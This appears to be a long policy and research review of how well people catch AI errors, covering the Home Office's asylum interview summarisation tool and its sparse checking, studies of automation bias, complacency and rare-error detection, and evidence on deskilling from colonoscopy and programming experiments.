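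The department's case for a lighter checklist would no longer hold after that change. A language model can handle two nearly identical files differently, so it has something like human variance, and a reviewer who reads one of its letters learns much less about the next. VA has also had trouble checking people's work. GAO found breakdowns in the regular review of medical exams that contractors perform for complex claims. As of July 2026, VA had not fully carried out 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made since 2021 for improving disability compensation.

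### Asylum decisions before the AI summaries

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, decides asylum claims. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), reports that delays had left a record number of claimants waiting, more than 139,000. The Home Office then cut the number of cases awaiting an initial decision from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, and to below 50,000 a month later.

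This lowered quality, as Tuckett (2026) reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* after becoming chief inspector. The Home Office had recruited more than 800 decision-makers in about nine months of 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the core units was meeting its quality target. Of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey, 84% believed that senior managers put quantity first.

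Checking was also weak. Technical specialists grade a selection of decisions and interviews, and the target is for 75% to receive one of the top two grades. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met that standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office calculated 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists' work every two months, but some units had stopped these checks. Where the checks continued, senior caseworkers found only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory. In a small exercise in late summer 2025, a central team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 contained too little evidence to support a decision.

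The Home Office already had a high error rate, doubtful checks and two versions of its own score before it introduced AI summaries, so a failure to catch errors in today's asylum decisions can't simply be attributed to AI.

### A pilot in which specialists read everything

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short document for the person deciding the claim. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarizes official information about conditions in the claimant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. The Home Office delegated part of the work of getting to know a case to these tools, but they don't decide claims.

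The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on trials held between May and December 2024. The summarization trial ran for two eight-week periods in two decision-making units. Sixty staff used the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, with 15 in a comparison group each time. Participants logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or to lack information, and staff handled those cases as usual. With the remaining summaries, decision-makers saved an average of 23 minutes (32%) when reviewing transcripts. A spot check of finished decisions found similar quality in both groups.

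That last result applies only to summaries that had already passed a specialist, so the trial did not test what happens when the faulty 9% reach decision-makers. It also depends on the department's ordinary quality scoring, which the chief inspector later found inadequate. The time savings are based on participants' own records of their work. In addition, 23% of users said they were not fully confident in the summaries, but that figure appears to come from a survey that only 26 people answered, so it represents about six people.

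The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the trial technically simple. Some users said that without them the tool saved hardly any time. Checking was also harder, because a decision-maker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source. Johari (2026), a legal commentator, objects that the tool reconstructs a claimant's account without indicating where its version differs from the original.

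### After the rollout

The summarization tool went live for all asylum caseworkers in late April 2026. In the same week, an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching them. The responsible minister replied in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that decision-makers must read all the evidence, that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document, and that arrangements for continuing evaluation and feedback were being set out. He did not mention any screening of summaries before use.

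The Home Office later checked some of the summaries. Its specialists examined 203 between April and July, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published results do not account for the other 19. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that reached it failed.

These numbers are public largely because the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, spent six months collecting ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the group estimates that 0.3% of summaries were checked. This assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the average number of cases the Home Office handles each month. The Home Office has not published the true total.

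The group's estimate of 70,000 may well be too high. The tool came into use only at the end of April, and the department can handle a case in a given month without summarizing an interview. In November, fewer than 50,000 people had been awaiting an initial decision. But even if the estimate is ten times too high and the tool produced only 7,000 summaries, checks would still have covered less than 3% of them, down from 100% in the trial.

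The group also infers that the tool performs worse in use than it did in the trial, because 22% is well above 9%. This inference is weaker, since the specialists seem to have applied different tests. In the trial they removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. After the rollout, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), they scored each summary on five criteria, but a summary failed only if it was "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored 2 or below for factual consistency with the transcript.

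Another of the five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score does not automatically fail a summary. Suppose a woman says in her interview that the police detained her twice and that a cousin has since received threats. A summary that mentions only the cousin contains nothing false and could score well for consistency. A specialist might still fail it for being useless as a guide to the case, but the form doesn't require that, and two specialists might reasonably disagree.

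Omissions are also the errors that a busy reader is least likely to spot, because a missing detail leaves no trace in the summary, whereas an invented one may look odd beside the rest of the file. Newer models may not solve this. When Illingworth tried four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, he found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. Relins and Birks (2026) explain in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, why summaries are so hard to score. Unlike a risk score or an image label, a summary cannot be marked right or wrong by a standard fixed in advance, and "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead".

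Caseworkers could supply the missing information, since they have both the summary and the transcript. The Home Office gave them an inbox for reporting bad summaries, and it received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the failure rate the specialists found held for even 7,000 summaries, more than 1,500 would have been faulty. Caseworkers may have missed the faults, or corrected for them without reporting them. In either case, the department would not have learned about them.

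The claimants, who know best what they said, can't help. The Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI, and they can't see or correct the summary. (Appeals are a separate safeguard, with its own backlog.)

Checking of the policy search tool has declined further. In April the minister told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, though staff were still using the tool.

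### The Home Office's reply

The department says that people decide the claims. Trained caseworkers use the tools only to help navigate interview records and policy information, a spokesperson said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), an account of WIRED's reporting. The spokesperson also said that the Home Office regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The chief inspector is aware of concerns about the tools but has not confirmed whether he will inspect them.

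Critics dispute how much protection this gives. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by an Open Rights Group campaigner and a university colleague, states that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source. That appears to contradict the minister, but both statements can be true, because caseworkers could be required to read the transcript without having to compare it with the summary line by line and record any differences.

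The campaign group's broader claim that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries is too strong, because specialists checked 203 of them. A fairer claim is that nobody screens the summaries before use and that the routine check on decisions doesn't examine them. That check covers whether the caseworker considered all the documents, so it could reveal that a caseworker had ignored the transcript, but only if the neglect showed in the decision.

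### Can the Home Office save the time and keep the scrutiny?

Relins and Birks argue that a public service can't get all the time savings of general-purpose AI and also keep all the human scrutiny meant to make it safe. They recommend that police forces stop using such AI operationally until there is adequate evidence. The asylum tool is a good test of their argument because ministers have claimed both that it saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read everything.

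If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, decision-makers normally spend about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript, and those with a summary spend about 49. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But some of the saving could be harmless. Decision-makers sometimes return to a case after a gap, and several users in the trial said the summary reminded them what it was about. Knowing the outline of a case may also help them read the full transcript faster and understand it just as well.

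This probably doesn't explain all 23 minutes, though. The obvious harmless way to save time is to go straight to the important passages, but a summary without references doesn't show where they are. The trial also didn't measure how much of each transcript people read. Its evidence against overreliance was that the people interviewed did not feel the summaries had influenced them, but people can't reliably judge this about themselves.

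Specialists could take over the scrutiny, as they did in the trial, but the 23 minutes did not include their time. To find omissions they would have to read the transcript. Suppose that this takes them an hour per case:

| Share of summaries checked | Specialist time per case, averaged over all cases | Time still saved per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.2 minutes | 22.8 minutes |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 17 minutes |
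| 38% | 23 minutes | none |
| 100% | 60 minutes | 37 minutes lost |

On these assumptions, Relins and Birks are right about individual claimants. Properly checking every summary would take more time than the tool saves, so a department that wants to save time has to accept most summaries without a check or after a caseworker's quicker read.

Their argument is less convincing as a defense of how little the Home Office checks now. Checking one summary in ten would preserve about three-quarters of the saving and give the department a far better idea of how often the tool fails, provided that the marking form included omissions. This would not directly help claimants whose summaries went unchecked, but it would help managers decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the tool.

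There is also some doubt about whether the tool has saved time. The Open Rights Group calculates that the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The group uses this to question ministers' claims of efficiency. These figures do not show that the tool slowed anyone down, since a smaller backlog or a shortage of experienced staff could also reduce the number of decisions. But the Home Office gave up screening every summary to save time, and it has yet to publish evidence from the full rollout that the tool saves any.

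## How well do people catch AI errors when they are busy?

A Home Office caseworker who reads a faulty AI summary beside the full transcript has everything needed to spot the fault, but may still miss it. The detection rate is the share of such errors that people catch. Institutions seldom know their own rate, but experimenters can measure it by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch.

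A reviewer who has the skill to find an error can still miss it for several reasons. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. A benefits clerk in this state stops opening the payslips behind the AI's income figures. *Automation bias* means following a system's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Here the clerk opens the payslip, sees a different figure and accepts the AI's anyway. The *rare-target effect* doesn't require a machine at all. People who search for something that seldom turns up are more likely to miss it when it does, so a clerk who has found nothing wrong in 200 claims may pass the next one too readily. (Skills that fade over years are a separate problem.)

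Complacency and bias overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes both largely to attention and reports them in experts as well as novices. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent bias.

### Monitoring a system while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between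 low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting a routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

People therefore stopped monitoring the automation well only when steering and fuel also needed their attention. The constant condition included routines with low reliability, so a system that behaves the same way for a while may make its operators less watchful even if it isn't excellent.

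The result may not carry over fully to office work, because a clerk can put a file down while a pilot has to keep steering. It probably applies best to staff who glance at AI decisions between phone calls and their own claims, and least to reviewers whose only job is checking.

### Errors that seldom turn up

In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people's miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which calls the effect stubborn.

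People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no judgments, separates these two possibilities:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the checker flags, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A checker with a higher criterion needs stronger evidence to flag an item.

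*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them. Their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations toward answering "nothing there", which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed only slightly, and that change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

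This matters for an institution whose AI is improving, because a better AI makes errors rarer. Suppose that the benefits office checks all 10,000 of its monthly claims and that its reviewers have a sensitivity of 2 throughout. At first their criterion is 0. The AI then improves, and their criterion may or may not rise to 1:

| AI's error rate | Reviewers' criterion | Detection rate | Errors escaped | Correct claims flagged |
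|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 84% | 63 | 1,523 |
| 1% | 0 | 84% | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1% | 1 | 50% | 50 | 225 |

The AI makes 75% fewer errors, but if reviewers require stronger signs of error before they query a case, the number they miss falls by only about a fifth. This change also spares more than 1,300 claimants an unnecessary query, so the reviewers aren't simply being careless.

A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are not. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A clerk who is good at catching misread payslips may still overlook the one file in a thousand in which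 the AI has merged two households.

The effect may be weaker in an office than in a laboratory. The shift was much larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. In some classification tasks, the effect reverses without this feedback, and people stretch the rare category to include more cases. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Some misses in laboratory searches are just hasty key presses. Nearly all of this research uses images, so applying it to claim files is an inference.

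### Wrong advice on the screen

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

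| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to a detection rate, and it is below 60% even for the most experienced group. More radiologists may have noticed a problem than the figures show, because some may have doubted a wrong suggestion but then chosen another wrong rating. The experiment tested responses to supposed AI advice, and a deployed product might make mistakes less often or on different images.

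Language models give advice in fluent prose, and users can often choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

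Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points on each. The model is old, but the trial tested the physicians more than the model because the researchers planted the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, found that cues about the AI's accuracy raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

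Showing sources does not reliably stop people from accepting AI errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. When physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their correct answer in about 65% of cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

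Those numbers are small, but they bear on the asylum summaries, which were hard to check because they lacked references. References would let a caseworker find the relevant passage quickly, but they might also reassure one who finds a passage that seems to match and looks no further. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the drop.

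*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people tend to defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, and that false agreement is more common among junior trainees and non-specialists. An overloaded office may have many such staff. At the Home Office, for example, decision-makers typically left after about 11 months.

At the extreme, people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, they set reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had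 no AI, those who had it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the AI also made people more confident, even after errors.

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people who consulted the assistant adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. That would put their detection rate below 20%, but these people had chosen to ask for help with a puzzle, which is a different job from reviewing. Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map", according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

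### Does better AI make people try less?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people relax when the AI is good. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The résumés drew on an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time and knew roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practiced on 12 résumés with feedback, and the other 32 counted toward a bonus of up to $20.

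| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | about 75.4% | about 74.4% |
| Time per résumé | 20 seconds | about 30 seconds | about 19 seconds |

This experiment doesn't prove that better AI makes people lazy, though people often cite it as proof. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer. The difference in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI scored higher on a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, but that difference was only of borderline statistical significance.

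Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions for the two AIs differed in several ways besides the percentage. Recruiters were told that one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which difference they were reacting to. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

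Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% on its own. Since each decision was a yes or no, every override either fixed a mistake or created one. Recruiters must therefore have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones per hundred résumés. Many recruiters were too willing to overrule the AI, because missing its errors could not by itself have pulled accuracy below 85%.

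The formula for escaped errors assumed that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns, checking reduces the total number of errors only when

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review reduces total errors only if f, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, stays below about 1.2%. As the AI gets more accurate, reviewers have to be better at telling its errors from its correct decisions. An office can relax this condition by letting a reviewer send a doubtful decision for a second look instead of overturning it alone, but this takes more staff time.

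### Fewer mistakes, more of them the machine's

People can miss some of an AI's errors and still make fewer mistakes than they would without it. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for possible ligament tears. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and almost half of the remaining mistakes were due to automation bias. Per hundred scans, mistakes fell from about 13 to fewer than 4, of which the AI induced fewer than 2. If the clinicians would have avoided those AI-induced mistakes on their own, the AI prevented about 11 mistakes for every 2 it caused.

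The dermatology assistant also helped more often than it hurt. After seeing its advice, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Even in the cognitive surrender experiment, people gained 25 points when the AI was right and lost 15 when it was wrong, so they would be better off on average as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time.

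Most trials of language models in medicine have had similar results, and *AI Consilium* summarizes several. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, it improved decisions about patient care, but physicians took longer. A synthesis by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a language model on average outperform clinicians alone at several kinds of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varies and the risk of publication bias is substantial.

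Outperforming unaided people is a low standard for people working with AI if the AI alone would do even better. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either the 2025 trial or a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that their assistant was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, a higher share than the physicians got right with its help across the whole study.

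Judged on accuracy alone, dropping the reviewers may sometimes be correct, but the institution would then have no warning if the AI's errors became more common. Keeping reviewers who mostly follow the AI gives only a little more protection. The knee-scan study suggests that the mistakes that remain tend to come from the AI, and a second reviewer who sees the same advice may well repeat them.

### Which of these experiments made people busy?

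Writers often cite this research as evidence about overload, but most of the experiments did not test it:

| Experiment | Participants | Did the researchers vary workload? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, automated monitoring | 40 people | Yes: one task or several |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, baggage screening | Volunteers | No, only how often targets appeared |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 27 radiologists | No |
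| Dell’Acqua, résumés | 181 recruiters | No |
| ChatGPT-4o trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians | No: everyone had 75 minutes for six cases |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 46 physicians | No |
| Knee scans | 40 clinicians | No |
| Shaw and Nave, reasoning puzzles | 1,372 people | Yes: time pressure in one of three experiments |

Twelve minutes for one written case is more than many doctors get with a patient. Most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have also used fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Such cases leave out the interruptions and unfinished conversations of an ordinary clinic.

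In the puzzle experiment with time pressure, correct AI answers made up for some of what people lost by hurrying. Wrong answers lowered accuracy whether or not people were in a hurry, so more time alone would not have solved the problem. Similarly, in research on rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with no time limit and searches limited to a few seconds in how far people's criterion for reporting a target shifted. However, the tasks with tight limits also tended to be simpler.

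Direct evidence that busy people catch fewer of a machine's errors comes mainly from one small experiment in 1993, which was about divided attention more than haste. Haste probably matters too, since a reviewer with five seconds can't open a payslip. But nobody can apply a detection rate from these studies to an overloaded office.

The office can at least calculate how many errors would escape if its detection rate were low. In the earlier example, an AI decided half the claims, staff checked all its decisions, and 320 errors a month escaped at a detection rate of 60%. At 20%, about what the inexperienced radiologists managed, 440 would escape. That is still well below the 700 that escape when hurried staff decide every claim themselves.

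But the office might not notice such a drop. If the AI's error rate tripled at the same time, reviewers would still find 180 errors a month.

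## Does relying on AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

*Deskilling* means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a system does the work that would build or maintain it. It is slower than a lapse in a reviewer's attention, which can come and go within an afternoon.

A benefits office could lose the skill of judging claims in three ways. Experienced clerks who now mostly approve the AI's decisions may get rusty. Clerks who join after the AI arrives may never learn to judge claims themselves. And as senior staff retire, the office may decide it no longer needs to replace them. Practice can probably restore a faded skill, but training a beginner takes longer, and an office with no experts left has nobody to do it.

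### Bainbridge's ironies and cognitive offloading

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation can weaken the skills of people who run industrial plants. The operator of an automated plant has to watch for trouble and, when it comes, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has been monitoring a machine may have become an inexperienced one. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this point to people who check the output of language models. Bainbridge also argued that automating the easy parts of a task can make the hard parts harder (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

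The studies she cited compared experienced operators, who moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, with inexperienced ones, who made it swing around the target. They show that experience improves control, but they did not follow operators as they lost their skill. They also tested how well people handle controls, which is different from noticing that a machine is wrong.

*Cognitive offloading* means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviews research on what triggers it and how it affects thinking. Its examples are harmless, such as setting a phone reminder for an appointment, but offloading can become a habit. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which some people answered hard trivia questions with Google's help and later got easier ones. Thirty percent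 of them didn't try to answer any of the easier questions from memory. They may well have known the answers, so this looks more like a loss of willingness to recall them than a loss of knowledge.

*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing how well people check. Researchers secretly added information to the external records that participants were using in place of their own memory. The participants rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the false items as real. A caseworker who remembers an interview only through its summary might also miss false information in it. A caseworker who still has the transcript, and time to open it, is better off than those participants.

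### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

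*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

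Something other than AI may have caused part of the decline. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they were initially highest, as one would expect if those initial rates had been partly luck.

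The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did *with* AI in the second period. That is lower than their rate before they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Randomized trials have found that AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for more of the loss. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for preventing cancer, did not change.

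A newer trial did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that turned up at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

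| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. The confidence interval for that group includes a fall of about five points, so a large lasting loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because they were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did no more than 25 examinations in the final phase.

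The two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the AI is gone. That would also explain how doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience could decline within three months, which seems too fast for them to have forgotten their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors at a hospital that adopts AI permanently would keep using it, as the Polish doctors did. But a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use.

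These studies measured how well doctors do the task, not how well they check the AI. In colonoscopy the two overlap when the AI overlooks a polyp, because the doctor can find it only by searching the rest of the bowel, as in unaided detection. They don't overlap when the AI marks a harmless fold of tissue, since the doctor can judge the mark by looking at it. None of the studies reported how many polyps doctors caught that the AI had missed. The best evidence on this point is an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people helped by the AI moved their eyes over less of the image and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps.

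### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Beginners who rely on AI may not acquire the skill at all. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. All of them had written instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

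The quiz tested the skills people need to supervise AI, which include understanding concepts, reading code and finding out why a program fails. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, which they expect to matter less as AI does more of it. The group that used AI averaged 50%, and the group that didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

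The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more mistakes while they worked. The median programmer ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it, and the errors that came up only without AI tended to be ones that forced people to understand the library.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

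| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
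| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who relied on the AI to check their code learned the least. But the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The groups also had only two to seven people each, too few to support firm conclusions.

The experiment also lasted only about an hour, while professional skills take months or years to form. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and had no reason to expect they would ever use Trio again. The debugging questions come close to testing the skill of checking, but nobody planted errors in the AI's code to see who would catch them. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions people's use of the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

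*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from controlled experiments, which repeatedly find that AI can improve people's immediate performance while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, though the outcome varies a great deal with how they use it. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning across the economy, because nobody has the data to tell. Experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and companies' far larger records of AI use show how workers use the skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

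There is also evidence that AI can help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies. The sample is very small, but the difference from the programming experiment makes sense, because a system that marks overlooked polyps corrects trainees' mistakes, while an assistant that writes the code prevents trainees from making any.

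### Less effort is not the same as less skill

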